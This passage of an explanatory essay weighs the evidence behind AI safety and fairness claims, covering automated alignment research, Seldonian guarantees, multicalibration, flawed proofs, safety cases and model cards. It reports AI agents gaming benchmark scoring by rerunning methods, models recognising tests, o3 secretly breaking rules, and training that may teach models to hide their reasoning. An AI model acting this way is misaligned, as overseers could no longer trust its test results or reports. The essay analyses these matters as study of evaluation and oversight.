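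Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, and can monitor models after release. They also look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. This last check gets weaker if models write down less of what they are doing, because a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them.

### Automated safety researchers

The best recent evidence for relying on tests is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including flattery, deception and revealing private information, and the agents succeeded with all ten.

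For each failure, four agents first surveyed existing research. Five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes and shared the results. A separate program scored every attempt on three to five benchmarks without showing the agents the test questions. A method's combined score was zero unless it improved results on every benchmark.

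Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 85%, for example, would have closed three quarters of the gap.

Chen and colleagues checked in several ways for the kind of narrow success that misled OpenAI. They hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method improved on the original model in all ten cases. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The new models did better in almost every comparison in Petri, a test in which another AI system invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns. These checks were needed because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark.

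The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

The check for side effects was weak. In the detailed results, scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic reported in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities. The check used only 200 prompts for this ability, so it could reliably reject a method only if the score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing changed. A company that looked only at whether a model passed could adopt a safer model without noticing that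 it had become worse at following instructions.

In another experiment, a weaker Claude model created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour that Petri does not measure.

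Flattery in GPT-4o was a failure that people had already named and could measure. The study is encouraging for such failures, because agents may find a promising fix within hours once someone has written several good tests. An earlier Anthropic study concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations. Agents in that study also exploited its scoring in ways the researchers had not expected.

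The study provides little evidence about failures that nobody has specified. Chen and colleagues chose failures that were already widely studied, and each secret benchmark tested the same failure that the agents were trying to fix. They write that without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to improve against. One could test whether the fixes also reduce other failures by letting agents work on nine failures and then measuring a tenth that they had not been told about. The tenth could improve or get worse, since Chen and colleagues also note that reducing one failure can worsen another.

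AI agents could look for unknown failures, but someone would then have to judge whether their findings are right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, partly because AI systems with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 97% of the time if they are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are copies that miss the same things.

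Chen and colleagues' study has a mild version of this problem. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, and none of the methods they reported came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, also confirmed the cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that most of the cheating was caught, because such attempts still tend to show up in the model's written reasoning.

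*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also warns that training agents to satisfy human reviewers will leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. This is a prediction, and the study of the ten failures could not test it because it used benchmarks instead of human reviewers. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 90. If training removes those 90, the agent's work has improved, but reviewers will find none of the remaining 10 and may conclude that they no longer need to check.

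## Does a proof remove the hidden failures?

A guarantee also covers cases that nobody has tested, so a technique that has one should have fewer hidden failures. Some fairness techniques already have guarantees that the benefits office could use. But proven systems have also failed, usually for reasons that the proof could not have revealed.

### A fairness guarantee, step by step

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) introduced Seldonian algorithms. The user sets a limit on some kind of unfairness or harm, and a maximum probability $\delta$ that the algorithm exceeds it. For example, the benefits office might want the flagging rates of its two groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points, and accept a 5% risk of a larger gap.

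The algorithm splits the office's past cases into two parts. It trains a single candidate model on one part, optimizing it to be accurate and likely to pass the test that follows. It then runs the candidate on the other part, the safety data, and computes an upper confidence bound on the gap. If the bound is 5 points or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

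Hoeffding's inequality provides such a bound. If $\hat{d}$ is the gap in the safety data and each group has $n$ people there, the bound is

$$|\hat{d}|+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

For an observed gap of 2 points, the result depends on how much safety data the office has.

| People per group in the safety data | Upper bound on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.1 points | No Solution Found |
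| 3,000 | 5.5 points | No Solution Found |
| 5,000 | 4.7 points | Model returned |
| 20,000 | 3.4 points | Model returned |

Let $D$ be all the data, $a(D)$ the algorithm's output, and $g$ the true gap minus the limit, so that $g$ is positive when a model is too unfair. The guarantee is

$$P\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The randomness is in the data. If 100 offices each drew their own data from the same population and ran the algorithm, at most about five should get a model that exceeds the limit.

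"No Solution Found" counts as a success here, because an office that gets no new model introduces no new unfairness. This makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. If 90 of the 100 offices get no model, the guarantee allows five of the other ten to get an unfair one. An office should therefore ask how often the algorithm returns a model on data like its own.

The safety data must not be used to choose the candidate, since a model chosen for looking fair on some data will tend to look fairer on that data than it really is. For the same reason, the office can't keep training new candidates and testing them on the same safety data until one passes. If each attempt had a 5% risk of passing an unfair model, ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of passing at least one.

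Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of approximately 95%. The probability is approximate because this experiment used Student's t-test, which needs less data than Hoeffding's inequality but relies on an assumption that is only roughly true. In another experiment on the same students, the Seldonian algorithms reliably stayed within all five fairness limits, while two leading fairness techniques without such a guarantee each broke at least one.

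The guarantee requires more data and makes predictions less accurate. In *Seldonian Toolkit*, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues used a Seldonian algorithm to predict invented house prices with similar accuracy in two postcodes. It returned no model until it had about 1,000 data points. Ordinary regression predicted the prices more accurately but broke the fairness limit every time.

Getting no model is tolerable if the office can keep using its old one. It is less helpful to an organisation that must decide now and has no acceptable system to return to. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a model someone else trained. A college with a locked commercial system could at most run the safety test on the system's scores and stop using the system if it fails the test.

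The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, which may not have been true of Amsterdam's welfare applicants. Giguere and colleagues extended the method to cases where the mix of groups changes. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the user must know the future share of each group, or at least a range for it. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), the extended method found no solution in up to five of ten runs at some settings. It also would not help if the people within a group changed, for instance because a new law made different families eligible for benefits.

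*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same safety test to language models. The assumption that requests will resemble the safety data is harder to defend there, since attackers deliberately write requests that don't.

### Multicalibration

A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the outcome. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. In one common definition, for every group $G$ and every range $I$ of predictions,

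$$\Big|E\big[\mathbf{1}_{x\in G}\,\mathbf{1}_{f(x)\in I}\,(y-f(x))\big]\Big|\le\alpha$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for person $x$, $y$ is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Each indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives 500 men and 500 women a 20% risk of an illness, and 150 of the men and 50 of the women become ill. The model is calibrated overall, but the true rates are 30% for men and 10% for women. A multicalibration algorithm checks a list of groups for such errors and corrects any above a set tolerance, in this case by changing the predictions to 30% and 10%. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.15. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least some fixed amount, and it can't go below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. It stops only when no group on the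 list has an error above the tolerance.

The theory of multicalibration came first. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that an algorithm can efficiently achieve multicalibration for any collection of large groups. The groups must be large because the definition averages errors over the whole population. If the allowed error $\alpha$ is 0.01 and a group's members with predictions in some range make up a tenth of the population, their predictions can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points on average. If they make up a hundredth, their predictions can be wrong by any amount.

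Doctors have used the technique to predict health risks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Noam Barda and colleagues at Clalit, a large Israeli health provider, had no records of COVID-19 patients to learn from. They took a model of severe respiratory infections and adjusted its predictions to match the death rates reported for different groups. Once Israel had enough patients to test the model, it rated 15% of them as high-risk, and that group included 88% of those who died. The theorem could not have guaranteed this result, because it did not cover whether the reported death rates would apply to Clalit's patients.

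The largest known use is at Meta, which runs the algorithm described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) on hundreds of models, producing over a million predictions a second. The algorithm searches for groups among the features it is given, so it doesn't need a list of them. In live tests on 27 models, it did significantly better than a simpler correction on 24. But these tests measured how well the models predicted, so they don't show that any group of people was treated more fairly.

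Meta also compared results with and without the algorithm on 120 models. One standard measure of error improved for 89% of them, but some models got worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of those and found mostly mistakes by engineers, such as training and test data that clearly came from different populations. Such data again violated the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones, this time before the model reached any users.

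Over 11 public datasets, the algorithm with the original theorem reduced multicalibration error by only 1.4% on average, and it made the error worse on four of them. Isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that ignores groups, reduced the error by 9.6%, and Meta's algorithm reduced it by 56%. The theoretical argument for Meta's algorithm is less rigorous, though. The algorithm should give multicalibrated predictions if its repeated corrections converge, but in practice it stops as soon as another round would make its predictions worse on held-out data. Meta therefore chose an algorithm partly on test results, even though the goal of multicalibration came from theory.

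Ordinary training sometimes achieves multicalibration without a separate step. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which standard calibration methods gave better multicalibration on some tasks than holding out part of the data for a dedicated correction. One likely reason is that the held-out data could have improved the original model. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) offers a theoretical explanation. If a network made a systematic error on a simple group, a slightly larger network could correct it and lower the overall error, so a network with the lowest possible error should have few such mistakes. Real training rarely finds the lowest possible error, so a developer still has to measure whether the groups are well calibrated.

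### A wrong proof

Adam is a method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. Its regret is how much worse it does over time than the best single choice in hindsight. The 2015 paper that introduced Adam included a proof that its average regret falls to zero, but the proof was wrong.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives an example in which Adam adjusts a number $x$ between −1 and 1. The loss in successive rounds is $2.1x$, $-x$ and $-x$, repeating forever. The total over three rounds is $0.1x$, so the best choice is −1. Adam moves against the slope of the loss, but divides each step by the recent size of the slopes. In the simplest version, which uses only the current slope, this makes all steps about equally long. Adam therefore takes one step left for every two steps right and ends up at 1, where the total loss is highest.

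*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) identified errors in the original proof that Adam converges and proposed a corrected method, AMSGrad. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, then found that the proof for AMSGrad was also flawed because it treated settings that could differ as equal. They supplied a new proof. The earlier counterexamples to Adam covered only some settings, but Heilman and Mohanty showed that one exists for every fixed choice of Adam's two memory settings, and for several popular variants.

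Adam is still the most popular method of its kind, and developers used it or a close variant to train GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. The false theorem did little harm because engineers never had to rely on the proof. They can see whether the error falls during training and change the settings if it doesn't.

### Code that does not match the proof

People who rely on differential privacy can't see whether it is working. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested a training method whose inventors claimed $\varepsilon=0.21$. At that level, adding one person's record should change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.23, apart from a tiny allowance.

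They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. They then used each model's error on that image to guess whether the model had trained on it. Their test flagged 4.9% of the models that had trained on the image and 0.17% of those that had not, a ratio of about 28. Even after a generous allowance for chance, $\varepsilon$ had to be at least 2.79, about 13 times the claimed value.

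The method protects privacy by adding random noise during training, and the code added too little. It divided the noise by the number of examples in each batch (4,096), which the calculation had already taken into account. The inventors accepted the finding and began fixing the code. With the correct amount of noise, the trained models were much less useful, so the bug had also made the method look better than it was.

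Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim. They knew of two similar bugs in other privacy software. An audit of this kind can disprove a guarantee, but a failed attack does not show that the guarantee holds. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports that some auditing methods missed bugs that another method caught. In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), an older method detected a similar noise error only when the claimed $\varepsilon$ was small.

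### A theorem that leaves something out

In 2017, most Wi-Fi networks relied on the WPA2 security standard. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new key. Cryptographers had proved that this key stays secret and that the method for encrypting data with it is secure. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) noted that nobody had found an attack other than guessing passwords in over a decade. He and Frank Piessens then found one that works even though the key stays secret.

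If the router gets no reply to its third message, it sends the message again. An attacker can block the reply, and many devices responded to the repeated message by installing the same key a second time. This also reset a counter meant to make each packet's encryption different, so the device encrypted two packets with the same secret numbers. For example, if the device adds 7 to the digits 4 and 2, it sends 11 and 9. An eavesdropper who guesses that the first digit was 4 can work out the 7, and then the 2, without learning the key.

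The proof for the encryption method assumed that the counter never repeats under one key. The proof for the four messages did not cover when a device installs the key. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concluded that the flaw had survived a formal proof because people had studied the two parts separately but apparently not together. Dwork and Ilvento found the same problem with fairness, where two decision rules can each be fair alone but unfair in combination.

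Proving something about the whole system is much more work. The WPA2 specification has more than 3,000 pages. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published three years after the attack, presents the first model detailed enough to detect it. The paper also gives the first formal proof that, in that model, the patches manufacturers had adopted prevent the attack.

### Moral assumptions nobody examined

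A theorem about fairness can be correct and apply to the real system, yet acting on it can still be unfair. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, argues that fairness researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their moral assumptions implicit. For example, Dutta and colleagues showed that collecting more information about a disadvantaged group can make a model fairer to that group without making it less accurate for anyone else. Cooper accepts the mathematics but objects that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, which disadvantaged groups in the United States already face more than others. Collecting more data only about these groups would add to that burden.

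Fazelpour and Lipton give a simpler example in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. A judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts, treats all groups equally. Most fairness metrics compare groups, so they can't detect that the judge violated each defendant's right to a proper hearing. Similarly, a model that flags every benefits applicant has no gap in flagging rates between groups, so a Seldonian algorithm with enough data could certify it.

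Cooper suggests that researchers vary their moral assumptions to see whether their conclusions still hold, as they already do with mathematical ones. This is useful, but it can't show which assumption is right. The office can measure whether its applicants have changed since last year, but people may never agree on whether fairness requires equal flagging rates.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed building AI systems that come with a proof of safety. Their approach, called "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

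In a hypothetical insulin pump, the world model assumes that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 30 to 50 points, and the specification requires the level to stay at 70 or above. If the patient's level is 180, the verifier can allow at most (180 − 70)/50 = 2.2 units. The proof is correct, but if the patient has just exercised and each unit lowers the level by 70 points, that dose would bring it down to 26, which could be fatal. The designers could widen the assumed range to include 70 points, but the limit would fall to about 1.6 units for everyone, and most patients would get less insulin than they need.

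Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the available models and measurements of the physical world are far too imprecise for anyone to prove that a powerful AI system will be safe. Supporters reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system when events contradict the model. This reply is fairly convincing for an insulin pump, where a wrong prediction shows up in the next reading, but weaker for a system that gives advice to millions of people, because the harm may develop slowly and be hard to measure.

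Writing a specification for such a system would also be hard, since nobody has a formula for harmful advice. Supporters suggest starting with narrow tasks whose dangers engineers can define, such as running a power grid. To answer the objection that proofs about large neural networks take too much computation, they propose having an AI system write a small control program and a proof that the program is safe. A simple checker could then verify the proof, so nobody would have to trust or understand the AI system. But this moves most of the risk to the world model and the specification, which the checker does not test.

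In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) think proving safety in every situation is the wrong aim for robots and self-driving cars. No one has done this for a car in real traffic, and the methods tend to be slow and overcautious. The paper proposes instead proving that the probability of failure is below an agreed threshold, then lowering the threshold as the system improves.

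This is more feasible, but the thresholds can be demanding. He and colleagues cite one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Developers therefore have to rely on models and simulations, and He and colleagues warn that a simulator that differs from the real world can make a system look safer than it is.

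The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach directed by Dalrymple. For narrower systems, *SMC-ES* (2026) presents an algorithm that designs controllers and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that their probability of breaking a safety rule is below a chosen limit. The guarantee covers scenarios drawn from a model of the environment, so it depends on how accurate that model is. Such proofs are not yet possible for large chatbots.

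### What a proof changes

When a technique with a guarantee fails to do what the theorem states, either the proof is wrong, the code doesn't match it, or one of the listed assumptions is false, whereas a heuristic technique can fail for almost any reason. Engineers can check each of these three possibilities, often before anyone is harmed. For example, the benefits office can compare this year's applicants with its safety data, and a privacy team can spend eight hours attacking its own models. Having so few possible causes also makes failures easier to trace. Cryptographers worked out within weeks which assumption behind SIKE had failed.

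The WPA2 attack did not violate the theorem about the key, so checking its assumptions would not have revealed the attack. Someone had to ask whether a secret key was enough to keep the data private. The office faces a similar question about its 5-point limit, and the people it investigates may be able to answer it better than the engineers who wrote the proof.

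## How can unproven claims be flagged?

A theorem states its assumptions, so engineers can check them. The developer of a heuristic technique has no such list but can still write down what the tests covered, what has to stay true for the result to hold, and who is responsible for it. Mathematicians, doctors, climate scientists and safety engineers all have conventions for this. Some take one word and others hundreds of pages, and they differ a lot in what a claimant has to admit.

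### Calling a conjecture a conjecture

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn asked whether speculative mathematics is dangerous. Physicists were giving mathematicians striking results that rested on intuition, and some mathematicians had begun to work the same way. *How Are Programs Found?* (2016) summarises their complaints. Speculative work easily goes wrong because no proof corrects it. Other researchers can't tell which parts are reliable, and newcomers get confused. Whoever supplies the proof gets little credit, because the credit has already gone to the person who guessed the result.

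Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation but wanted authors to label it by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". They also wanted authors to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever proves the result. Under this rule, Amsterdam's data scientists would have had to present the claim that reweighting evens out wrong flags as a conjecture. Readers would then know what type of support the claim had, but not how strong the evidence was or which applicants it came from.

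Mathematicians have disagreed about what to call unproved work. Jaffe and Quinn called it "theoretical", by analogy with theoretical physics. One of the mathematicians in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* preferred "speculative", objecting that a speculative argument is no more a theory of something than a poem is.

The best-known reply came from William Thurston, whose work Jaffe and Quinn had used as a cautionary example. He had announced a theorem about how three-dimensional spaces split into simpler geometric pieces, but never published a full proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his reply often forget he was defending himself.

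In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argued that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding rather than by proving theorems, and that this understanding spreads largely through conversation between people who already share a way of thinking. Early in his career he proved theorems in one field so quickly that other people left it, but with three-dimensional spaces he put his effort into teaching others how to think about them. Readers can't tell from the label "theorem" or "conjecture" how well people understand a result, since a group may understand a conjecture very well and a theorem may be usable only by the person who proved it.

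Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that informal channels may satisfy a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power, but that he should be careful about assuming they meet other people's needs. They also suspected that his analysis applies better to sciences whose tools for establishing reliability are weaker than proof. Machine learning is one of these sciences, and both sides are partly right about it. The council of welfare recipients in Amsterdam needed a written label because it couldn't join the data scientists' conversations, but it couldn't have learned from any label whether anyone at the city understood why reweighting worked.

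### Grading the evidence

Doctors who write treatment guidelines often use GRADE, a system from the early 2000s. For each outcome, a panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have flaws, disagree, provide too little data, or cover different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter, or if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.

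The evidence for ether in 1846 would have started with a low rating, because nobody had run a randomised trial. But patients who would otherwise have screamed slept through their operations, and an effect that large can raise the rating by two levels, to high. The evidence that the heart drugs of the 1980s prevented deaths came partly from randomised trials, but a panel could have lowered the rating by one level because the trials were small and by another because they mostly measured extra heartbeats.

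Amsterdam's claim that reweighting would work on new applicants would have received a lower GRADE rating. The city had no randomised comparison, so its evidence would start at "low". The data scientists had also tested the model on the same applications that revealed the bias, and those applications were at least a year old. These problems would reduce the rating to "very low", meaning that the evidence provides little information about new applicants, not that reweighting fails. Because a panel must give its reasons, critics can dispute each one separately. But GRADE doesn't require anyone to specify what result would prove the claim wrong.

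The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the probability of a result, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence depends on the amount of good evidence and how far experts agree. For example, in its 2021 report the panel stated with high confidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run.

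This distinction would help in describing the chatbot filter that blocked all 3,000 dangerous answers in a test. Its developer could write that the failure rate is extremely likely to be below 0.1%, but that confidence in this estimate for public use is low, because the only evidence is one test that the developer ran itself, on answers nearly all in English. Reporting only "95% confidence" would hide this weakness.

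But readers often misunderstand the words. In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, people who read sentences from the panel's reports took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%, even when they could look up the definition. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared next to the word.

### Model cards and system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with every model. The card has sections for the model's intended use, the data behind it, test results, ethical concerns and caveats. Developers should report the results separately for different groups and for combinations of groups, which would reveal a lending model that rejects every man in one racial group and every woman in another.

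Many developers leave out the parts of a model card that would make them look bad. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 74% had a section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% on evaluation. Without a limitations section, a reader can't tell whether the developer looked for limitations and found none or never looked.

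Companies that build the most capable models publish longer "system cards", which also cover the safeguards around the model. They sometimes describe the limits of their evidence quite clearly. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the written reasoning of several released models during training, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. It found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

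OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is less consistent. The company treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw those abilities out, but it also says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level. If a test gives only a lower bound, a low score can't rule this out without further argument, such as a safety margin large enough to cover later improvements. OpenAI says it applies such margins. It also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Few model cards list such conditions, which outsiders would need to see to know when to ask questions.

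### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that AI companies and governments could use it too. The same year, Anthropic wrote that probably nobody can mathematically guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world, but that a safety case should still be clear enough to check and ideally bound the probability of a catastrophe. A complete safety case could run to hundreds of pages. Here is a very small one for the chatbot filter.

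| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In public use, the filter lets through at most one in 1,000 dangerous answers |
| Evidence | The filter blocked all 3,000 dangerous answers in a test |
| Argument | The test answers were independent and resemble those that users will provoke, so the result carries over to public use |
| Recorded doubts | Only 100 of the answers were not in English, and attackers will reuse any gap they find |

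Unlike a model card, this case includes an argument, and the argument is where it fails. A reader who knows that 30% of real answers will be in other languages can see exactly which step to reject.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found that people writing safety cases for AI sometimes don't explain why their evidence is enough to support a claim. In one published example, the claim that a system "poses no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, without any such explanation.

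Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety cases for beginning too late. In most of them, the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to start with the choice of training data and continue until the company retires the model. The developer would keep a log of hazards and what it did about each. Some risk always remains, and a named "risk owner" would have to decide whether to accept it.

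Training made OpenAI's o3 secretly break rules less often, and one suggestion is that the developer could accept the remaining rule-breaking as a risk. But some of that improvement may disappear outside tests, so the risk owner would misjudge the risk they were accepting if the log listed only the test result.

Safety engineers call a safety case that exists only to approve a decision "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, should have caught the design flaws behind the fire. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, so the doubts were on record but nobody had resolved them. Nancy Leveson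 has argued that the format encourages such failures, because people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

A company can also produce a good safety case that the person who approves it doesn't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is becoming more likely because companies are in a hurry and can have an AI system write a case that looks coherent. They also warn of "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts.

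One proposal is for decision-makers to write a statement of what they understand. Their understanding could be tested by having them retell the case in their own words, predict what would change if one piece of evidence were weaker, or find the flaw in a plausible argument written by a machine. They would also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, an official in Amsterdam could have admitted not knowing how the software computes its weights, which hardly matters, and not knowing why shares of wrong flags that were equal in old data should stay equal in new data, which matters a great deal. Because of the second gap, the official would have to find out, justify relying on someone who knows, or not approve the model.

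This comes close to Thurston's view that what counts is what people understand, not what they have on paper. There is little evidence yet that the method works. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company and on a book's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They concluded that it was usable and had improved the safety case as they applied it, but they were judging their own method and have not yet given the tests to any decision-maker.

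On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. This proposal applies to an earlier stage than most of the cases that Feakins and colleagues criticised. It does not require full safety cases, which OpenAI describes only as an ideal to work towards.

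It is useful for someone other than the claimant to raise doubts. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the team's case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to answer the report before senior leaders review the case.

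The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full adoption would be a large improvement, but worried that the guidelines rely on listing risks one by one. OpenAI had recently reported an example of this problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways that existing tests did not capture. A dissenter might have anticipated some of these failures, but a list would still omit any that nobody anticipated.

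In November, OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to check some of its claims. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will assess four of these claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will also publish a list of questions it could not assess, which those making claims rarely do themselves. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz notes that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

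### A claim record for Amsterdam

A claim record is a short entry that gives far more information than the word "conjecture" but takes less work than a safety case, which is too much to write for every small change to a model. Amsterdam could have written this one before its pilot.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After reweighting, the model wrongly flags about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants |
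| Type of support | One test result, with no guarantee and no accepted explanation |
| Population tested | Applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the same ones that revealed the bias. No newer applications. Parents not checked as a group |
| Assumptions | New applicants resemble earlier ones, about as many of them need investigating, and staff judge cases in the same way |
| Refuting observation | Among new applications, a gap between groups, in either direction, that is too large to be chance |
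| Owner | The manager of the pilot |
| Review date | After the first 800 applications, and again at the end of the pilot |

The entry for the population tested would have exposed the main risk, because anyone filling it in would have had to write that the model had only looked fair on the data the team had used to find and fix the problem. The obvious next step would have been to repeat the test on applications from after March 2022, again with no consequences for the applicants. The city might then have seen the reversed bias before the model led to any investigations.

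Checking the assumptions would have exposed a different problem. The share of training cases that needed investigating was much higher than the share of applicants whom caseworkers normally flagged, which suggests that the model would flag far too many people. The team could have noticed this mismatch without a pilot.

Writing down what result would refute the claim would have led the city to ask whether the pilot was large enough. The first version of the model had a gap of 4 points between Dutch and other applicants. If the pilot covered 800 people from each group and wrong flags were about as common as before, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 3.5 points, so the pilot would have detected a true gap of 4 points only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 1,300 people per group. If the city had done this calculation beforehand, it could have planned a longer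 pilot or agreed in advance to treat a small gap as inconclusive, which might have prevented the later disagreement about what the pilot showed.

A review date might also have prompted the city to correct its public register, which still includes its favourable claim from before the pilot.

A good record is easy to write once the failure is known. No entry here predicts that the bias would reverse, and a team in a hurry could have written "representative sample of applicants" under "population tested". The record works only if its entries give details that someone else can check, such as the dates of the applications.

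### Do flags change decisions?

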